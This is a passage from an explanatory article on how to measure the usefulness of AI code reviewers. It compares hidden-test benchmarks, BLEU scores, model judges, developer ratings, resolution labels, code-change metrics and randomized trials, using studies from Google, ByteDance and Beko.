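Training the agent can make its critic out of date. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) found that comments from a critic that had stopped learning became less useful as the agent improved, and the paper's method updates the two together.

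### Scoring reviewers by the revised code

The same idea can test AI reviewers on real pull requests. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned 234 comments by human reviewers into automated tests that fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. An AI reviewer comments on the pull request, a coding agent revises the code using only those comments, and the hidden tests run on the result.

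| AI reviewer | Comments per pull request | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% |

This method rewards comments for leading to the right fix, not just for identifying the right problem. In one pull request, a human reviewer objected that a database field could hold only 200 characters and asked for a field without a limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it to 400 characters or documenting it, and the revised code failed the test.

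The researchers checked 92 of the other comments by hand and judged 84% useful despite the low scores, often because they raised problems that the human reviewers hadn't. A good alternative fix may also fail the tests, since 82% of them inspect the text or structure of the code instead of running it. Human comments score 100% only because the researchers removed every comment that the coding agent couldn't act on.

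The score also doesn't penalize noise. Claude Code posted four times as many comments as Codex, which gave it more chances to raise a problem that a test covers. Both passed 38.1% of the 42 tests that run the code. A fuller score would also count what the agent broke while acting on the other comments, as the disruption rate does.

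## How to measure usefulness

Most published figures about AI reviewers come from measures that are easier to apply than hidden tests. Researchers compare AI comments with human ones, ask a model or a developer to rate them, or track what happens to the comment thread or the line of code afterwards. These measures can give different results for the same comment, so a reviewer that does well on one may do badly on another.

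### Similarity to a human comment

Researchers have often scored an AI comment by comparing it with what a human reviewer wrote about the same code. The usual score is BLEU, a measure from machine translation that rates from 0 to 100 how much two texts overlap in words and short phrases.

*Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples where BLEU, which measures how closely a tool's comment matches the wording of a human reviewer's, doesn't reflect the comment's quality. A human reviewer wrote "We don't need super here", and a tool wrote "Unnecessary call to super". People rated the tool's comment as excellent, but its BLEU score was only 17.5. In another case, the human reviewer asked "swallow?", meaning that the code caught an error and then ignored it. A tool asked "stringbuilder?", which was unrelated to the problem. Its BLEU score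 was 70.7 because the two comments share a question mark, which is half of each comment.

Jiang and colleagues had people grade 5,164 generated comments. The correlation between BLEU scores and the human grades was only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best method that compares meaning instead of wording reached 0.47.

Even a perfect comparison of meaning could give a useful comment a low score, because the human comment is only one of the things worth saying about the code. If a colleague had commented on the name of the shop's `average_rating` function, a warning about the empty list would score close to zero.

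### Quality as judged by a model

A language model can grade a comment with or without a human comment to compare it with. This is cheap, but the grade depends on what the model is asked. In the pull request where a human reviewer wanted a text field without a length limit, Claude Code suggested a limit of 400 characters. Zhang and colleagues report that a model judge found that the two comments raised the same concern. The judge was right, but only the human reviewer's fix solved the problem.

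A judge can also make the same mistakes as the reviewer. Sun, Xu and colleagues judged BitsAI-CR's comments with the same ByteDance model that they had trained further to write them. If that model misunderstands a piece of code, it may write a false comment and then approve it. The tests in *CRJudgeBench* showed that judges also tend to accept wrong comments. A team that uses a judge should therefore have people label a sample of comments and report the judge's accuracy on good and bad comments separately.

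### Separate scores for the verdict and the comment

Some AI reviewers also give a verdict on whether to accept the change. A verdict is easy to score, but it can be wrong even when the comment is right. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this with three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku).

The models reviewed 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. Every patch passed the ordinary tests of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers used stronger tests and checked each label, classing 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. The models could search the project and run code.

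More effort helped, but even at high effort Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%. The researchers then had Opus and Sonnet, two of the three models tested, judge whether each review named the defect that made the patch wrong. The table covers all 495 reviews of wrong patches.

| Verdict | Named the defect | Named part of it | Did not name it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
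| Rejected the patch | 146 | 23 | 36 | 205 |
| Accepted the patch | 111 | 64 | 115 | 290 |

The reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong patches and named the defect in 52% of the reviews, but they did both in only 29%. In 111 reviews, the reviewer described the defect correctly and then passed the patch. A developer who read one of those comments could have fixed the defect, but a system that merges code automatically after a favourable verdict would have let it through.

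Scoring reviews by their verdicts can also make a true comment look like a mistake. The reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times, which a verdict score counts as false alarms. In 18 of these cases, the reviewer described a real defect that the project's official fix also has.

No person checked how the models classified the comments. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. A reviewer that described such a problem and accepted the patch may have made the right decision.

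To score a comment separately, researchers need to know what the error is, not just whether there is one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for this, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains long solutions to difficult questions. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked where it went wrong and why. A model judges whether the solution is correct and describes any error it finds, and another model compares that description with the expert's.

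The table shows the best score any tested model reached on four of the tasks. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, so the two columns of scores are not directly comparable.

| Task | Verdict (F1) | Error correctly described |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% |
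| Arguments with the right verdict but a wrong reason | – | 40% |

The last task most closely resembles checking a critic. The model reads an argument whose conclusion about whether a program works is correct but whose reasoning is faulty, and has to find the fault. The human baseline was only 26%. People and models both seem to miss bad reasoning when the conclusion is right, although experts also disagreed about what the fault was.

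Verdict scores also did not capture some differences between models. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at describing the errors. These models are old, and many of the flaws were inserted on purpose, so the rates are weak evidence about current critics.

### Precision and recall

Many studies treat human reviewers' comments as the full list of real problems, which makes both precision and recall unreliable.

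Comparing a tool's comments with those of human reviewers can give misleading results, because the human comments are incomplete. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem with AutoCommenter, Google's AI reviewer, which checks code against the company's best-practice guides and links to the relevant page. A human reviewer may mention a problem once and expect the author to fix it everywhere, may not know every rule, or may look only at the changed lines. When AutoCommenter found problems the reviewer hadn't marked, the comparison counted its comments as wrong, which lowers the measured precision. The measured recall can be too high, because the human comments leave out problems that both the reviewer and the tool missed.

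A tool with high precision can also suppress many useful comments. The AutoCommenter team first posted only comments in which the model had at least 98% confidence. They then read several hundred results and found that about 80% of the suppressed comments were correct. A team can easily repeat this check by sampling the comments its filter removes, but the sample won't show problems the model missed.

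### Ratings from developers

Developers can say whether a comment helped, but they rarely do. Developers at Google gave explicit feedback on about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in code review and 2% of its comments in their code editors. Vijayvergiya and colleagues calculate the "useful ratio" only from comments with feedback, and it eventually passed 80%.

If 10% of comments receive feedback and 80% of that is positive, developers have called 8% of all comments useful and 2% not useful. The other 90% received no feedback, so the true share of useful comments could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

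The people who rate a comment may also differ from those who don't. The AutoCommenter team checked this partly by asking 15 developers from other teams to rate about 370 comments that already had feedback, without showing them that feedback. They rated 60% of the comments useful, close to the 54% from the developers who had received them. The check did not cover comments that had received no feedback.

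The raters' explanations were more useful than the totals. Raters noted that some guides were too long or covered several topics, and that some correct remarks, such as one about a missing full stop, weren't worth a fix. The team switched off comments linked to 17 guides. Without those comments, the useful ratio in the same sample would have been 74% according to the raters and 66% according to the original developers.

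Ratings were even rarer at Beko, a home appliance company. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied three software projects there that used an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. The tool reviewed 1,568 pull requests, but the researchers received ratings for only 38, with an average of 3.46 out of 5. Only ten people answered a further short survey, and eight of them gave the top mark when asked whether they agreed with the comments. Cihan and colleagues suggest that dissatisfied developers were less willing to answer the survey.

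### Resolved threads

Beko also required authors to label every comment before merging a pull request. They chose "resolved" if they had carried out the suggestion, "won't fix" if the comment was wrong or impossible to follow, and "closed" if they had left the code alone for another reason. Authors labelled 73.8% of 1,408 comments as resolved.

These labels are more informative than GitHub's single button, but they don't show whether the code changed. The researchers counted 88 commits, or saved sets of changes, after the AI comments and before any human ones, and another 69 after human reviewers had commented. The total was 157 commits, compared with about 1,040 "resolved" comments. One commit can address several comments, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about the labels. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have clicked "resolved" when another label was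 correct. Developers who have to choose a label before merging have a reason to pick the one that needs the least explanation.

### Later changes to the code

ByteDance's Outdated Rate depends on changes to the code instead of clicks. Sun, Xu and colleagues define it as follows:

Outdated Rate = seen comments with a changed line ÷ all seen comments × 100%.

The calculation covers comments that the code's author saw within a one-week window. A comment counts as outdated if a later commit changes any line it flagged.

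An unrelated edit counts as much as a fix. Suppose an AI reviewer suggests a longer explanation of the shop's line `return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)`. The author ignores the suggestion but later renames `ratings` to `scores`. This changes the line, so the comment becomes outdated, as it would after a fix.

Suppose authors see 100 such comments in a week and act on 15. If unrelated edits touch the flagged lines of 12 others, the Outdated Rate is 27%, almost twice the share that authors acted on. In general, if a is the share of comments that authors act on and u is the chance that the flagged lines would change anyway, the rate is

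a + (1 − a) × u.

Sun, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a code change after a comment doesn't prove that the developer was responding to it. At ByteDance, the share of comments followed by a change to the flagged code peaked at 26.7% for Go. If 10% of the comments that developers didn't act on were followed by unrelated edits to that code, developers would have acted on about 19% of all comments. If 20% were, that figure would fall to about 8%. The comparison rate for human reviewers, 35–46%, also includes unrelated edits.

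Comments on longer line ranges inflate the rate of outdated comments more. If each line has a 1% chance of an unrelated change, a comment on 20 lines has an 18% chance of becoming outdated by accident. An automated reviewer could therefore raise its score by flagging whole functions, which would also make its comments harder to use.

The measure also misses some fixes and counts others that don't last. Alenezi gives the example of a comment saying that a function for reading quantities accepts −3, although it should reject everything that isn't positive:

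1. The author reformats the line. The comment becomes outdated, but nothing has improved.
2. The author blocks negative numbers, but the function still accepts zero.
3. The author moves the check to another function and corrects it. The problem is now fixed.
4. Someone changes that other function, and zero gets through again.

A measure based on changed lines counts the problem as solved from the first step, although it is not gone until the third. Alenezi ran such a measure on artificial revision histories with known defects. It reported a fix in 460 of the 631 cases where the problem was still there. It also missed 41 real fixes because the fix added code around the flagged line without changing it. Alenezi wrote the histories to include these situations, so the numbers do not measure how often they happen in real projects.

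Vijayvergiya and colleagues at Google used a better check. They took 6,000 pairs of files, each containing the version AutoCommenter had commented on and the version the author merged. They ran the model on the merged version to see whether it would make the same comment again. In half of the pairs it did not. They read 40 of those pairs and found that the author had fixed the problem in 80%. Authors therefore resolved an estimated 40% of the comments (50% × 80%).

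A sample of 40 is small, and sampling uncertainty alone puts the estimate anywhere between about 33% and 45%. Even so, the hand check showed that one in five of the apparent fixes was an unrelated change, which the Outdated Rate doesn't account for. The estimate is several times the share of comments that received positive feedback, so most developers who fixed a problem did not click anything.

### Why published action rates differ so much

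Published action rates run from under 1% to over 70%. The table shows how much the definitions vary.

| Study | AI reviewer | Comments counted | What counted as acting | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | code-review-gpt | Comments that started threads in merged pull requests | A model judged that the author had carried out a suggestion | 0.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Several | Code suggestions | The merged code was closer to the suggestion than to the original | 16.6% |
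| Sun, Xu and colleagues | BitsAI-CR, Go only | Comments the author saw | Any flagged line changed | 26.7% |
| Vijayvergiya and colleagues | AutoCommenter | Comments on files that authors later merged | The problem was gone, with a correction from the hand check | About 40% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot | Inline comments | Somebody marked the thread as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cihan and colleagues | Beko's tool | Comments with a final label in merged pull requests | The author chose "resolved" | 73.8% |

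Some of the gap is real, because the tools differ in age and quality. code-review-gpt was a simple tool that ran on models that are now old, while the Copilot data come from early 2026. But the two highest rates count clicks, and the four lower ones depend on the code.

The choice of denominator matters as well. Beko's figure leaves out comments that authors never labelled, including some that arrived after the pull request had closed. To see the effect, imagine one AI reviewer that posts 100 comments. Authors read 60 of them and fix the problem in 18. Unrelated edits change the flagged lines of another 6 that they read. They mark 45 comments as resolved and 15 as "won't fix", and leave 40 without a label. All of these rates describe the same reviewer:

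| Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed ÷ all comments | 18% |
| Fixed ÷ comments read | 30% |
| Flagged lines changed ÷ comments read | 40% |
| Marked as resolved ÷ all comments | 45% |
| Marked as resolved ÷ comments with a label | 75% |

Comparisons within one study are safer because they use one definition. For example, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that AI comments lead to changes less often than human ones. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, even studies of the same public collection of agents' pull requests reach opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents, projects and cut-offs they choose.

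### Effects on the finished work

A comment can lead to a change without making the code better. Zhong and colleagues therefore calculated 111 code metrics (numerical properties of source code) before and after each adopted suggestion. They applied only the changes related to that suggestion, so other edits could not affect the result. But many of these metrics measure size and complexity, which a good fix can increase. For example, restoring the shop's check for an empty list stops the product page from crashing, but it also makes the function more complex by adding a branch.

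Other studies measure the review process, for example by how long pull requests take to close. At Beko, the average rose from 5 hours 52 minutes before the AI reviewer to 8 hours 20 minutes afterwards. The same tool had a high share of "resolved" comments, so reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

Results also varied by project. In one, authors labelled 55% of comments as resolved, and the average closing time rose from 2 hours 48 minutes to 4 hours 38 minutes. In another, they labelled 90% as resolved, and the time rose from 20 hours 22 minutes to 30 hours 51 minutes. In the third, the time fell by almost half, from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes.

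Longer closing times could mean that authors were fixing real problems or dealing with useless comments. The figure also includes time when nobody was working on the pull request. Because the study compared two periods, other changes could explain the difference, such as the summer holidays, which the researchers say slow the company's work. The tool did not clearly reduce human reviewing. People wrote 0.31 comments per pull request before it was introduced and 0.28 afterwards, which was not a statistically significant difference. The tool wrote 3.65 per pull request.

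In a stronger test, Google switched on AutoCommenter in July 2023 for about half of its developers, chosen at random. Vijayvergiya and colleagues found no significant difference in how long reviews took, how much time developers actively spent on them, or how many rounds of comments they needed. Developers with the tool wrote code slightly faster, perhaps because they looked up fewer documents.

This result is stronger evidence against a large effect on review time than Beko's comparison. But AutoCommenter commented on only about 4% of changed files, so even very helpful comments would have changed the averages only slightly. The reported results also don't include defects, so the experiment doesn't show whether the code got better.

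### Two reviewers with the same precision

The common measures can favour the worse reviewer, as an invented example shows. Reviewers A and B examine the same month of pull requests. Both find the same five serious defects, and 90% of each reviewer's comments are correct, but A posts 100 comments and B posts 20. Assume each comment takes 2 minutes to read and each false one wastes another 10.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
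|---|---|---|
| Comments | 100 | 20 |
| False comments | 10 | 2 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Serious defects found | 5 | 5 |
| Correct comments about minor matters | 85 | 13 |
| Minor comments that authors act on | 65 | 5 |
| Action rate | 70% | 50% |
| Readers' time | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Readers' time per serious defect | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |

Precision and recall for serious defects don't distinguish the two. A has a higher action rate because many of its comments are nitpicks that authors can fix with one click. But A's comments take four more hours to read and identify no additional serious defects. Its 72 additional minor comments would each have to save more than 3 minutes to make up for the extra reading time.

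The calculation also holds only if people read every comment. If the defects are spread evenly through A's comments, authors who stop reading after the first 40 see only two of the five. A useful report would therefore give the number of serious defects that authors fixed because of the comments, along with the time everyone spent on the review.

### A test with and without the reviewer

To measure the effect of an AI reviewer, a company has to compare AI-reviewed work with similar work that had no AI review. It could assign whole teams at random to use the reviewer or do without it for several months. Assigning individual developers would be simpler, but people in the group without the tool might then read AI comments on their colleagues' changes.

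The reviewer should run for both groups but post its comments in only one. Researchers could then check how often the problems in the hidden comments get fixed anyway. Suppose authors fix 30% of the problems when they see the comments and 12% when the comments stay hidden, because they or a colleague notice the problem. The comments then account for the difference of 18 percentage points. Comparing the groups would also remove the effect of unrelated edits from a measure like the Outdated Rate. If a hidden comment warns of something dangerous, someone outside the team must be able to step in.

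The main result should be the number of serious defects that appear after the merge. People who don't know which group a change belongs to should rate each failure's severity and trace it to the pull request that caused it. Serious defects are rare, so the test has to be large. If 2% of pull requests are merged with a serious defect and the AI reviewer lowers this to 1.5%, the company would need about 10,800 pull requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it assigned whole teams to each group, because changes by one team resemble each other. Google reviews tens of thousands of changes a day, but the three Beko projects produced 4,335 pull requests over the whole study. A smaller company could have experts search a random sample of merged changes from both groups for defects, instead of waiting for failures.

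Researchers would also record the minutes that authors and human reviewers actively spend on each change, including time spent disproving false comments. The time until a pull request closes doesn't measure this, because a change can wait overnight while nobody works on it.

A test of usefulness should count the harm from wrong comments separately. For a sample of false AI comments, an evaluator would check whether the author changed the code in response and whether that change introduced a defect. If the shop's developer added `int()` because of the false comment about text, the test should count the damaged ratings against the AI reviewer, even though an action rate would count the change as a success.

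Results for human and agent readers should be kept separate. Suppose that after reading the comments, people fix eight defects and introduce one, while agents fix nine and introduce nine. The combined result is a net seven defects removed, which hides that the agents made no net improvement. Agents are easier to test because researchers can run the same task from the same starting point, several times with the comments and several times without, and count recoveries and disruptions.

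Such a test would still miss slow effects. A developer who learns a rule from a comment may write better code months later and receive fewer comments, which makes the reviewer look less active even though it helped. Human reviewers could also lose skills or become less careful. One developer at Beko worried that colleagues would assume the tool had already mentioned any problem worth raising. To detect some of these effects, the company could switch the reviewer off for both groups at the end of the test and compare the code they write and the defects they find. But this would not show whether people still understand the code well enough to change it several years later.
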